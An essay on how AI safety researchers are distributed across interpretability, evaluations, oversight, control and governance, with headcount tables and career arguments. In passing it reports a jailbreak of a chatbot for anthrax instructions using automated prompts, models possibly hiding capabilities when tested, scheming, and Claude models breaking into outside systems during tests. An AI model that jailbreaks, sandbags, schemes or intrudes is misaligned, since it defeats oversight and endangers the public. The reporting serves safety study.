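# Talent competition between interpretability and evaluations, oversight and governance work

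## The kinds of safety work that compete for people, and how many people each has

AI safety research is meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing large unintended harm. The field is small, and several of its branches recruit people with the same skills, which are programming, running experiments on language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and writing up the results. Interpretability uses a model's internal computations to understand or predict what the model does. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and they include outside audits of AI companies. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. Technical governance is the technical work that policy depends on, such as standards, audit methods, ways to verify that a company or country keeps an agreement, and monitoring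 of computing power.

A person who joins one branch of safety work is unavailable to the others. Most of the debate about this is over interpretability, which appeals to many newcomers but whose practical value is disputed. Some people in the field want a large share of interpretability researchers to move to other safety work, some want them to stay, and others want them to stay but work on different problems. All three groups need a rough idea of how many people each branch already has, which is surprisingly hard to find out.

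### One researcher, four offers

Suppose Ruth, a programmer who has spent a few years running experiments on language models, has offers from an interpretability team, an evaluation group, an oversight team and a government institute. She would use much the same tools in all four jobs, but her day-to-day work would differ.

On the interpretability team, Ruth studies what happens inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it produces the next word. In an ordinary week, Ruth runs a model on a few thousand prompts, saves the activations and trains a probe on them. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property, such as whether the model is stating something it represents as false. She then tests the probe on unfamiliar kinds of prompts and alters the activations directly to see whether the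 model's answers change. People call this approach pragmatic interpretability. It starts from a concrete safety problem and uses the simplest method that solves it, even if most of the model remains unexplained. On a team with more ambitious aims, she would work towards a near-complete account of how the model computes its outputs by splitting it into components, describing what each one computes and testing those descriptions by experiment.

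The evaluation group mostly studies the model's behaviour. Ruth writes tasks, such as repairing broken software, and scripts that score the results. She runs the model on each task many times as an agent, meaning it can take actions on a computer. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reports such results as a "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete, and needs to time skilled people on the same tasks for comparison. Ruth spends much of the week reading transcripts to find out whether the model failed, cheated or ran into a bug in the test. She also looks for signs that the model recognised it was being tested, since it might then behave better than it would in ordinary use or hide what it can do.

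The oversight team studies how to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor. One approach is debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to a hard question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Ruth knows the right answer and measures how often the judge reaches it. She spends much of her time looking for ways a debater can win with a false argument. In another approach, weak-to-strong generalisation, she trains a strong model on a weaker model's answers and measures how much it outperforms the weaker model.

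The government job is the most varied. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the UK's AI Security Institute trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The same team took about six hours to break the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The testers pass what they find to the company, which tries to fix it. The work can be fast. The institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the model was announced. Some posts involve less attacking and more writing. In one job description, the institute asks for someone to turn evidence from its evaluations into detailed accounts of how people could misuse AI for cyberattacks, and to explain them to researchers and policymakers.

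The corresponding US body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST publishes assessments of foreign models, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. It is also taking public comments until February 2027 on draft practices for measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user. That draft is a fairly pure example of technical governance. NIST requires US citizenship, so Ruth could apply for the research scientist post there only if she is a US citizen.

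These four jobs overlap. The UK's AI Security Institute works on oversight by debate as well as on evaluations, and its 2026 advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* was for a post on a Model Transparency team, whose subject is close to interpretability. The overlap means Ruth can change direction without starting again, but it also makes it harder to count how many people do each job.

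### What the choice costs

Having Ruth on the interpretability team means paying her salary and giving up the work she would have done elsewhere, which is the larger loss. Economists call the value of the best alternative use of her time the opportunity cost. Suppose a year of her work does 5 units of good in interpretability, 6 in oversight, 7 at the government institute and 8 at the evaluation group. The opportunity cost of the interpretability job is then 8, not 21, because she could have taken only one of the other three jobs. Showing that interpretability work is useful therefore doesn't answer a critic who agrees that it is worth 5 but thinks she would do more good elsewhere.

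The 5 must also be Ruth's own contribution, not a typical team member's. The effect of the marginal researcher, the next person to join or leave, can differ greatly from the average. A team of forty may have earned its reputation with the work of its first ten, while the forty-first person gets a leftover project and takes up an hour a week of a busy supervisor's time. An evaluation group with a queue of models and nobody to run the tests may instead gain more from its next hire than from its last.

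How much Ruth adds by joining the interpretability team also depends on who would have taken the job instead. If the runner-up is nearly as good, Ruth adds only the difference between them. The runner-up then takes another job, perhaps in evaluations, and displaces somebody there. Nobody can follow that chain very far, which is one reason career advisers in this field disagree even when they look at the same facts.

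Nobody can observe marginal value directly, so people use neglectedness as a rough proxy, meaning how few people work on a problem relative to its importance. The reasoning is that early arrivals take the most promising projects, so a newcomer can contribute less in a crowded area than in an empty one of equal importance. This is a plausible default, but an area may also be empty because nobody has a good idea of how to make progress in it, or because it has no senior people to train newcomers. In those cases, the low headcount is a reason to be wary of joining.

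Finally, people differ in their relative strengths. Suppose Ruth could produce six useful interpretability results or four useful evaluations in a year, and Karl could produce two interpretability results or three evaluations. Ruth is better at both, but she gives up one and a half interpretability results for each evaluation she produces, while Karl gives up only two thirds of one. Karl therefore has the comparative advantage in evaluations, and if both kinds of work matter about equally, he should do evaluations while she does interpretability. Together they would then produce nine pieces of work a year, compared with six if they swapped.

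Comparative advantage determines who should work in which area only when both areas are worth staffing, which depends on how much their results are worth. If one evaluation is worth more than one and a half interpretability results, both of them, including Ruth, should do evaluations. If it is worth less than two thirds of an interpretability result, both should do interpretability. So being better at interpretability isn't enough reason for Ruth to choose it. She would also need to know how much each area needs another person, which is why people look at headcounts.

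### Counting people

There are two counts of people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists safety organisations and estimates the staff of each in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025), an annual catalogue of the field, gives a staff range for most of the research agendas it describes. There is also a count of publications, for which a language model read the title and abstract of each of the 55,794 papers that the three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 to 2026. Adding up the entries by kind of work gives the following totals.

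| Kind of work | McAleese: FTEs | Arb Research: FTEs | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 | 384–934 | 657 |
| Evaluations | 100 | 361–690 or more | 55 |
| Scalable oversight | no separate figure | 20–80, without debate | 164 |
| AI control | 11 | 5–50 | 9 |
| Policy and governance | about 500, all non-technical work | left out | 26 |

AI control, in the fourth row, means getting useful work out of a model while assuming that it may try to sabotage that work.

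In September 2025, McAleese estimated that there were about 600 FTEs in technical safety and 500 in non-technical safety. The comparable estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. McAleese checked each organisation's team page, LinkedIn, and its publications and the names on them, then made "an intuitive guess". The technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 FTEs in total, and the fitted growth rate is 21% a year.

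On these figures, interpretability employs a fifth of technical safety researchers, slightly more than evaluations. That ordering could easily change, because each organisation gets a single label. McAleese files all 40 of Anthropic's people under interpretability, although Arb Research lists thirteen safety-related teams at the company and only one is called interpretability. The others work on evaluations, control, oversight, safeguards and more. McAleese also files Google DeepMind's 30 people, including its well-known interpretability team, under "misc technical AI safety research". Without Anthropic, interpretability falls from 122 people to 82, fewer than evaluations. Transluce, a nonprofit with 15 people, is also hard to classify, because it builds both AI tools that explain other models and agents that search for bad behaviour in them. Moving it from interpretability to evaluations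 would make the figures without Anthropic 67 for interpretability and 115 for evaluations.

The evaluations total has the same weakness. It consists of 50 people at the UK institute, 31 at METR and 19 at Apollo Research, but some of the institute's staff work on debate research or in its Model Transparency team rather than testing models. The two areas were probably of similar size in 2025, and this list is not enough to tell which was larger. The figure for control is more reliable because 10 of the 11 people work at Redwood Research, which specialises in it, but it leaves out the control teams inside the big companies.

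McAleese gives no separate figure for scalable oversight but includes it in "misc", the largest category, with about 190 active FTEs. That category also includes Google DeepMind, university centres and training programmes. Technical governance has no separate figure either. The non-technical list mixes regulators with think tanks and campaigners, such as the European AI Office (50 FTEs), the Centre for the Governance of AI (40) and the protest group Pause AI (20). Organisations labelled "governance" total 223 FTEs, but the list does not separate people who design audits or verification schemes from those who write policy briefs. Arb Research deliberately leaves out policy, including standards and other "technical policy". So neither count gives a number for the people a government would need to check compliance with an AI agreement.

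Readers of McAleese's post argued that the total is too low. One said Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, compared with the 30 on the list, and another was surprised at how few people were listed for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese replied that the list covers teams working full-time on safety, that the companies had been growing quickly, and that many of their staff may work on safety some of the time.

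A third reader argued that the current figure of 600 technical safety researchers is probably too low, perhaps by 50 to 100%, which would put the real number at 900 to 1,200. In 2022 McAleese estimated that there were under 50 such researchers in 2016, but the 2025 version puts the number for that year above 100. If each revision finds people the last one missed, the current figure has probably missed some too. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the revision comes from a change in method. The old model had each organisation start with one person and grow steadily, while the new one gives it its present size from the year it was founded, so that Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010. The change inflates the estimates for past years but doesn't affect the current one.

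There are better reasons to suspect an undercount in universities and companies, which the list hardly covers. Answering a forum question from 2024, *What happened to the 'only 400 people work in AI safety/governance' number*, McAleese suspected that safety work had grown faster in universities than in new organisations. A professor with two students on a safety problem will seldom appear on a list of safety organisations. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated the companies' safety staff and concluded that they might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Olson meant this as a criticism, but a full airliner carries a few hundred people, and McAleese's technical list gives Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta 90 between them. There are also overcounts, mostly among the non-technical organisations. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of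 Intelligence in Cambridge counts as 25 FTEs, but one staff member estimates that perhaps a quarter of its work concerns the risks of very advanced AI.

Arb Research counts people by research agenda instead of by employer, which avoids the problem of the single label. Its fourteen interpretability agendas add up to between 384 and 934 FTEs, three to eight times McAleese's figure, but many people appear under more than one agenda. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is listed under five, and the lists of names for "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability are identical. The total also includes related areas such as data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples. The reviewers spent about two hours on each agenda and say they are not specialists in most of them.

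The comparison between branches is still informative, because double-counting affects all of them. The twelve evaluation agendas add up to 361 FTEs at the low end, almost the same as interpretability. The high-end total is at least 690, since the review gives only "100+" for two of the largest entries, capability evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults). Two quite different methods therefore put interpretability and evaluations at about the same size. Within interpretability, the review gives 100 to 200 FTEs for reverse engineering, the core of the ambitious programme, and 30 to 60 for work under the pragmatic label.

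Oversight looks much smaller. The review has no estimate for debate, and its other oversight agendas add up to between 20 and 80 people. Most of them come from two entries, on AI systems that explain other AI systems and on training models to describe their own workings, and both could equally be called interpretability. Without those entries the total is only 3 to 30, which is surely too low. Google DeepMind alone has an "amplified oversight" team, and the review counts more than 500 people "in some sense" under the everyday work of training models to behave well, which includes a good deal of supervision research. Still, even several times the estimate for oversight would be well below the figure for interpretability.

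### The government institutes since 2025

Both headcounts date from late 2025, and the government institutes have changed since. Britain's AI Security Institute is bigger than McAleese's list suggests. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it had roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government money. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. McAleese counted 50 technical people there and 25 on governance. Replacing 50 with 100 raises the evaluations total to 150, which is more than the interpretability total even if all the listed Anthropic staff are counted under interpretability. Some of the difference may come from hiring after September 2025 and some from an original underestimate, and interpretability groups will have hired since then too.

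The institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year. Many of its staff turned down far larger sums at AI companies, so Ruth's offer is real but would be expensive to accept.

McAleese put the American centre at 10 FTEs, and The New York Times reported a budget of about $10 million for 2026. The centre has since changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relying on a report by The Information, said the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. If the centre has about ten staff, it would lose a large share of its experience. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as tiny, with no permanent leader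 and no longer publishing its research. One more researcher can matter more where few people work, and by that reasoning the centre is attractive to an American entering the field. But a newcomer also needs colleagues and a settled chain of command, and the centre is short of both.

### Counting papers

The conference papers are spread far less evenly across subfields than the headcounts are. Of the 55,794 papers, 2,328 (4.2%) dealt with AI safety, and the share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Interpretability has the most safety papers of any subfield, with 657 (28%). Scalable oversight has 164, evaluations of dangerous capabilities 55, and policy and governance 26. There are about twelve interpretability papers for every paper on dangerous-capability evaluations, although the two subfields seem to have about the same number of people.

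Some of that gap again comes from how the papers are labelled. Red-teaming (286 papers) and scheming and deception (34) have their own categories, but Arb Research counts both as evaluation. Adding them to the evaluations category brings the total to 375 papers and cuts interpretability's lead from 12:1 to less than 2:1. The interpretability count is uncertain too. A language model sorted the papers using only their titles and abstracts, and it had a separate, non-safety class for reliability and explainable AI, an older academic field that also tries to explain what models do.

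The rest of the gap reflects where people publish. An interpretability result, with a new method and a comparison against older ones, suits a machine-learning conference. An evaluation often produces a finding about one model that is out of date within months, and the finding goes into a report. Arb Research notes that OpenAI's system cards, the documents that accompany its new models, run to 60 pages and hold much of the company's public safety work. The UK institute shares a lot of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. People in governance write for ministries and standards bodies such as NIST, whose drafts are not published at conferences like NeurIPS.

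Counting conference papers misses much of the work on AI control. Arb Research lists 22 pieces of work on control from a single year, while the three conferences accepted nine control papers in eight years. The count also misses some interpretability work, since a large part of all safety research appears only as preprints, workshop papers and blog posts. But interpretability still has many conference papers, while control, evaluations and governance have few. Conference counts therefore make interpretability look more crowded, compared with these areas, than it is.

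Most of the growth in published safety research has also come from researchers outside the organisations that McAleese counted. A search of the full text of 954 of the 999 safety papers from 2026 found links to a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders in 150 of them, about one in six. In 2019, five of nine papers had such links. The search misses some affiliations (around a tenth, the compilers guess), but too few to change the result much. If interpretability papers follow the general pattern, most of the people who wrote the recent ones are academics who would otherwise be writing other machine-learning papers rather than working at METR. The people who face Ruth's choice are a much smaller group, the few hundred who work on interpretability at safety organisations and AI companies or are about to apply there.

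## The case that too many safety researchers choose interpretability

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, and by 2025 he had supervised about 50 newcomers to the field. That July he told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that anyone trying to spread people efficiently across safety research should expect interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed". Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, called the area "probably too popular" in a summary. Nanda's view carries some extra weight because his team recruits from the people drawn to interpretability.

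### What draws people in

Nanda calls interpretability "an enormous nerd snipe", slang for a problem so absorbing that technical people can't leave it alone. The appeal is that strange artificial minds are changing the world, nobody understands them, and interpretability might let people look inside. He says it appealed to him too. Wiblin asked whether AI control and scalable oversight were just as absorbing. Nanda answered that most safety researchers are bad at marketing, and seldom present control as the battle of wits against a possibly superhuman schemer that it could be. Several interpretability researchers are good at presenting their work, and outsiders mostly hear about the striking results without the caveats.

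Interpretability is also easy to start. A student can work through the free coding tutorials from ARENA, an AI safety training course, then replicate a paper and try to extend it, all in a free online notebook. Newer areas had less to offer beginners when Nanda spoke. He named control and "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. A beginner who does well can apply to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers. Nanda has found that a few months of weekly supervision there is often enough for a newcomer to get a paper into a top conference.

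All of this would attract people to interpretability just as strongly if the field needed no more researchers. Nanda thinks people can easily learn about interpretability, conclude that it is amazing and never consider anything else. He says a bias towards one field leads to "systematic bad resource allocation".

Some of these attractions are also decent reasons to join, though. Good tutorials let newcomers learn the basics alone, so adding people takes up less of senior researchers' time. Fascination is a worse guide to where people are needed, but Nanda points out that it has brought in people who would otherwise not work on safety at all, possibly including him. Those people would not have joined an evaluation group instead, so their choice took nothing away from other safety research.

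### Too many applicants or too many staff

An area can have too many applicants without having too many staff. Because teams can hire only so fast and mentors can supervise only so many people, much of the extra interest in interpretability ends in rejections. The surplus of applicants still matters to someone choosing where to apply.

Suppose an interpretability programme and an oversight programme have ten places each, with 200 applicants for the first and 40 for the second. Each applicant's score is the amount of useful work they would do, and in both groups the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The interpretability programme takes the top 5%, so its weakest successful applicant scores about 95. The oversight programme takes the top 25%, so its weakest successful applicant scores about 75. Someone who would score 98 in either programme therefore adds about 3 points by displacing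 that applicant in interpretability and about 23 points by doing so in oversight.

The example assumes that the two kinds of work matter equally and that Ruth is equally good at both. It also leaves out what the displaced person does next. Ability probably isn't spread evenly, either. Nanda thinks the best junior researchers are far better than the good ones. If so, an exceptional person adds a lot even to a crowded programme. So the argument is strongest for people who are good enough to get in but not outstanding.

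Nanda similarly says that someone who is "kind of indifferent" between areas should probably choose a more neglected one. He thinks it is great that Cody Rushing, whom he supervised at MATS, now works full-time on control at Redwood Research. He also worries that few people seem excited about making AI systems safe in the first place, through scalable oversight or training that holds up against deliberate attack. But he cautions that people are less interchangeable between areas than talk of neglectedness suggests.

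Nanda also said he was arguing as he did because "the current fraction is too high", but that he did not think it should be zero. He meant the share of the field that works on ambitious interpretability, and he was not calling for people to leave interpretability. That share would also fall if those researchers stayed in interpretability and took up more practical problems, as his own team has done. He told 80,000 Hours that interpretability as a whole still had plenty left to do and that he wanted more talented people to do it, though he wants even more of them in other areas.

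### The figures from 2023

Complaints about crowding predate Nanda's interview. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) mostly criticises the reasons given for thinking the research useful, and Segerie has since softened several of those criticisms. But part of the essay is about where junior researchers were going. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA were on interpretability. Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, drew 3.12 times as many participants to its interpretability hackathons as to its others. The interpretability places at MATS were among the hardest to get, and Segerie had seen people try hard, get rejected and lose motivation. Segerie, who also taught interpretability, admitted to having steered too many people towards it.

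These numbers cover beginners' choices of a first project, which are quite different from choices of career. ARENA teaches interpretability techniques, so it isn't surprising that students used them in their final projects. Segerie was less sure that senior researchers were also over-represented in interpretability. Conjecture and Redwood Research had partly moved away from it by then, while Apollo Research, DeepMind and OpenAI had new interpretability teams. The figures are also old. In a later review of the essay, Segerie was pleased that ARENA and MATS had broadened what they teach, so beginners may now be less drawn to interpretability.

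Even so, a commenter who strongly disagreed with the essay accepted that, on these numbers, junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight. Segerie had written that the opportunity costs "can be huge", especially for researchers at the big AI companies, and had listed alternatives such as benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and technical work on auditing, licensing and monitoring. The commenter's bigger criticism was that the essay hardly argued that these alternatives were valuable. Segerie conceded that the positive case for governance still had to be made, and hoped to make it in another post.

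That concession matters because Ruth can't tell from a low estimate for interpretability whether she would do more good at the government institute. The 2023 essay did much more to lower the estimate for interpretability than to support one for the institute's work.

### Commercial incentives

Nanda explains the crowding mostly by people's tastes, whereas *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a short post from October 2024, attributes it to the companies' incentives. At its peak, the space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget. The post explains this by noting that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. By analogy, a company that can see inside its models can find their inefficiencies and build better ones. It therefore has a commercial reason to fund interpretability, while the people doing the work believe they are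 doing pure safety research. Training programmes then prepare people for jobs with high pay and prestige, and newcomers copy whoever seems to be doing well.

The author argues that interpretability helps companies, citing Hyena, a design for faster language models whose developers tested it on interpretability benchmarks. The author suggests that researchers ask who will cite their work, since almost anyone can imagine a way for their own work to do some good.

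Commenters on *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* doubted both halves of the comparison. One pointed out that rockets accounted for less than half of the Apollo budget and that NASA tended to adapt existing military designs rather than supply new ones. Another knew of no major advance in AI capabilities that had depended on interpretability. A third agreed that commercial motives shape much of what AI companies call safety work, but was "quite skeptical" that interpretability gets much more money because it is directly profitable. The case for direct profitability as a motive may have become stronger since then. By mid-2025 Goodfire, a startup that wants to build products from interpretability, had raised $50 million without a product, which baffled Nanda. Some investors evidently expect the work to be profitable, although their investment doesn't yet show that it is.

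The more persuasive version of the incentive argument came from a commenter who focused on researchers' careers instead of companies' products. On this account, interpretability prepares people for ordinary machine-learning engineering better than other safety research does, so it is a safe choice for a young researcher, who can move to a very well-paid job if safety work doesn't work out. It also suits employers, who know how to judge the work and may later move the person on to building more capable models. Others in the discussion found the part about researchers plausible and the part about employers much less so. One doubted that DeepMind supports Nanda's mentoring in order to find engineers for its products. Another suggested a different explanation, that people who already like machine-learning engineering might choose interpretability because it resembles that work.

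The career value of the training explains why people prefer interpretability to writing policy papers. It explains less well why they would prefer interpretability to evaluations, since a year of building tests for AI agents would also look good to an AI company. Publications may help explain that preference, because a doctoral student needs conference papers and interpretability yields more of them.

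There is a little evidence on where such training leads. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Nanda about his career, the interviewer believed that seven of the roughly 50 people Nanda had mentored were doing important work at leading AI companies and that several more had important government or regulatory posts. That fits the idea that interpretability is a training ground, though it doesn't show how many of the seven work on safety. It also makes the crowding look less wasteful, because someone who spends a few months on interpretability and then joins a regulator has taken very little time away from the other branches.

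The simplest reply to the rocket analogy doesn't involve commercial motives. One commenter wrote that interpretability is popular because people can make progress on it, with well-defined projects and quick feedback. The commenter said that most research that could help control far more capable systems offers neither and is "utterly soul grinding" to work on, but thought more people should do it anyway. The post's author was open to being convinced that something like this was the main cause, but still mostly stood by the original claim.

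### Working where progress is easy

In December 2024 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made this complaint about nearly the whole field. His *The Field of AI Alignment* begins with the old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth thinks most safety researchers choose their problems the same way.

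Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, to explain how this could happen without anyone intending it. Alice spends a few months on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate. He soon has small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he is making progress on something, but can hardly measure whether it makes anyone safer. If the same thing happens with a few hundred people, most of the field ends up working on problems that yield quick results, whether or not they are the important ones.

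Wentworth also describes a version of this that happens in a researcher's own thinking. The researcher notices the hard part of a problem, sees no way to begin and switches to something easier. They justify the switch afterwards, for example by telling themselves that the easier version will still make some useful progress.

This is a good account of how a field could drift, but it doesn't show that the field has drifted. Wentworth mostly takes that as given and sends readers elsewhere for the arguments. He also grants that the easy problems might be the right ones. A commenter objected that progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like a direct attack on it, giving the example that most machine-learning papers contributed nothing to today's language models, yet the technology still advanced quickly. Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but replied that in alignment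 the poor work is also the work that spreads.

Even if Wentworth is right, the argument gives little support for moving people from interpretability to evaluations or oversight. The post's example of easy work is debate, which is a form of oversight. Evaluations fit the description at least as well. A team can write a set of tasks, run a new model on it and publish a score within weeks, and the score looks like progress whether or not the ability it measures matters. An evaluator can answer that governments and companies need such results now, which is a real difference from Bob's toy experiments. But that is a separate argument for the value of evaluations, and it needs its own support.

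Wentworth criticised interpretability less harshly than most of the alternatives. In the discussion under the post, Wentworth called 90% of interpretability work "crap" but didn't think the pressures on the field were too bad, and said it might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems given about ten times as much time. Wentworth called scalable oversight and model organisms "basically useless in practice" for aligning systems much smarter than people, except that demonstrations of alarming behaviour might help politically. On this view, Ruth would gain nothing by leaving interpretability for the oversight team. Wentworth would rather recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc to work on the hardest problems, in a community mostly separate from the present one, and none of Ruth's four offers is for that kind of work.

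Nanda and Wentworth also disagree about the value of quick feedback. Nanda says short feedback loops motivate him, and counts this among the reasons he is well suited to interpretability. Wentworth blames the comfort of quick results for leading people astray. Both could be right, since fast feedback can make researchers more productive without helping them judge whether the problem is worth solving.

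### Overvalued, overcrowded or popular for the wrong reasons

People who think too many safety researchers choose interpretability may mean that its results are worth less than its supporters believe, that it already has enough people, or that newcomers join for reasons that have little to do with safety. Any one of these claims can be true without the others.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, makes the strongest version of the claim that interpretability is overvalued. They argue that years of effort have failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave because the field rests on a mistaken assumption. If they are right, researchers would have a reason to leave interpretability even if only ten people worked on it. Nanda disagrees. He has given up on complete understanding, but says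 he has moved from seeing a low chance that interpretability matters enormously to seeing a high chance that it matters a fair amount. He doesn't think the expected value of joining the field has fallen much.

Nanda's own claim is that interpretability is crowded, which is compatible with thinking the work valuable. The claim depends on how much the next person would add, and there is better evidence of crowding among applicants than among staff. The headcounts show about as many people in interpretability as in evaluations, and many more than in oversight and control. Crowding therefore gives Ruth a reason to prefer the oversight team to the interpretability team, but much less reason to prefer the evaluation group, unless evaluations need more people than interpretability does.

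Bad reasons for joining a field weaken any argument from its popularity, though they don't show that the field is crowded or that its work is poor. A fascinating subject can still be short of people, and someone who came for the career prospects can do excellent research. But if hundreds of able people chose interpretability because the tutorials were good and the pictures were striking, their choice is much weaker evidence that it is worth doing than if they had compared it with the alternatives. Ruth has the same difficulty with her own enthusiasm, which may reflect a talent for the work or only that she met it first. Nanda advises people in her position to try more than one area before they settle.

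## The case for keeping researchers in interpretability

A crowded area can still deserve more people if its results would be valuable enough, or if it has little time to produce them. Supporters of interpretability make both claims. Some also argue that sending researchers wherever they look most useful is a poor way to get scientific discoveries, and others that many interpretability researchers would never have done other safety work. Each argument depends on a different assumption, and the claims about time and value are hard to reconcile.

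### The race with more capable models

The best-known appeal for more interpretability researchers is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025 by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Amodei wants the equivalent of a brain scan for AI models, which would probably reveal a tendency to lie or seek power even in a model that behaved well. He thinks a model's behaviour is unreliable evidence of such tendencies, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is an unreliable way to find out. He would bet strongly that such a scan will exist within five to ten years (by 2030 to 2035), but he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive sooner, in 2026 or 2027.

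Amodei therefore asked other AI companies to put more resources into interpretability, and invited academics and neuroscientists to join the field. He also argued that restricting chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of it to get interpretability ready. He isn't a neutral judge, because Anthropic was hiring for its interpretability team, as he mentions in the essay, and hoped to gain a commercial advantage from the work.

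Anthropic's target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In February 2026 it set a much narrower goal. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its old safety targets, the company aimed by 1 October to use interpretability to learn something "beyond behavioral methods alone" when it assessed new models. It had only moderate confidence in that part of the goal, partly because interpretability work on a new model might not be finished by the release date. Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. It reported that all its recent system cards included evidence from interpretability, but did not report how much this evidence had added to the behavioural tests.

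Some serious problems were found without interpretability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the written records of what the models did, and the fourth in a batch that this search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as severe. Signs of internet access are easy to see in a transcript, so these cases didn't test interpretability against transcript review. They do suggest that reading what models did is still the main way to catch such problems.

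Anthropic's overall evidence did not reassure METR's reviewers either. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. If "by 2027" means the start of the year, Anthropic will almost certainly miss its target.

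The urgency argument works only if extra researchers can make a difference in time. By Amodei's dates, the finished scan would arrive three to eight years after 2027. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) calls it plausible that its systems could do the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027, so the deadline is no later than it was. More researchers might bring the scan forward, but probably not by three to eight years.

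Amodei answers that the race is not all or nothing, because every advance makes it easier to find problems in models. That is reasonable, but evaluations and control can also offer partial protection soon. The shortage of time is therefore just as good a reason for Ruth to join the evaluation group, unless interpretability can reveal things that evaluators can't.

### What full understanding would be worth

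Some researchers think interpretability can succeed if they aim high enough. In late 2025, Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* described his team's shift from reverse-engineering models to more practical problems. Soon afterwards, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, defended the goal of reverse-engineering models in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

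The OpenAI researcher compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing out one value at a time. Each value is a small clue, and the clues can add up to a misleading picture. A debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the running program, often shows at once that several assumptions were wrong. The difference would matter most if a model were scheming, meaning that it only pretended to share its developers' aims, because its good behaviour would look the same as that of a model that did share them. The researcher also expects future AI to look very different from today's. If it does, a safety method that works for reasons nobody understands could fail without warning.

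The essay's author thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding, for example by replacing part of a model with their explanation of it and checking whether the model performs worse. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this sort, so researchers use easier tests and tighten them over time. The author sees plenty of room for measurable progress, though a sceptic could take the zero as a sign that full understanding is far off.

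Researchers have made some progress on the easier tests. In 2022 they explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had more than 1,500. The OpenAI team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the team trained its own models from scratch to be easy to interpret. The author guesses that the technique would extend to existing models.

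In the comments, readers argued about whether full understanding is possible. One wrote that if full understanding means a person can answer any question about a model, it is unattainable, because the model contains far more detail than anyone can hold in mind. Giving the person plenty of time to look things up doesn't solve this, because they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates their answer, which would again require taking in all the detail.

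The commenter had once been more hopeful about the weaker aim of finding answers that fall short of proof but are much more reliable than anything pragmatic methods can give. The commenter became less hopeful after the discoveries that models can compensate when researchers disable a component and that some components work against others, which make it hard to establish what any one part contributes. The commenter also couldn't see why anyone would still call the weaker aim ambitious, but wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue because they might produce new kinds of tools and carry over to future systems. The disagreement was therefore more about the goal than about whether anyone should leave.

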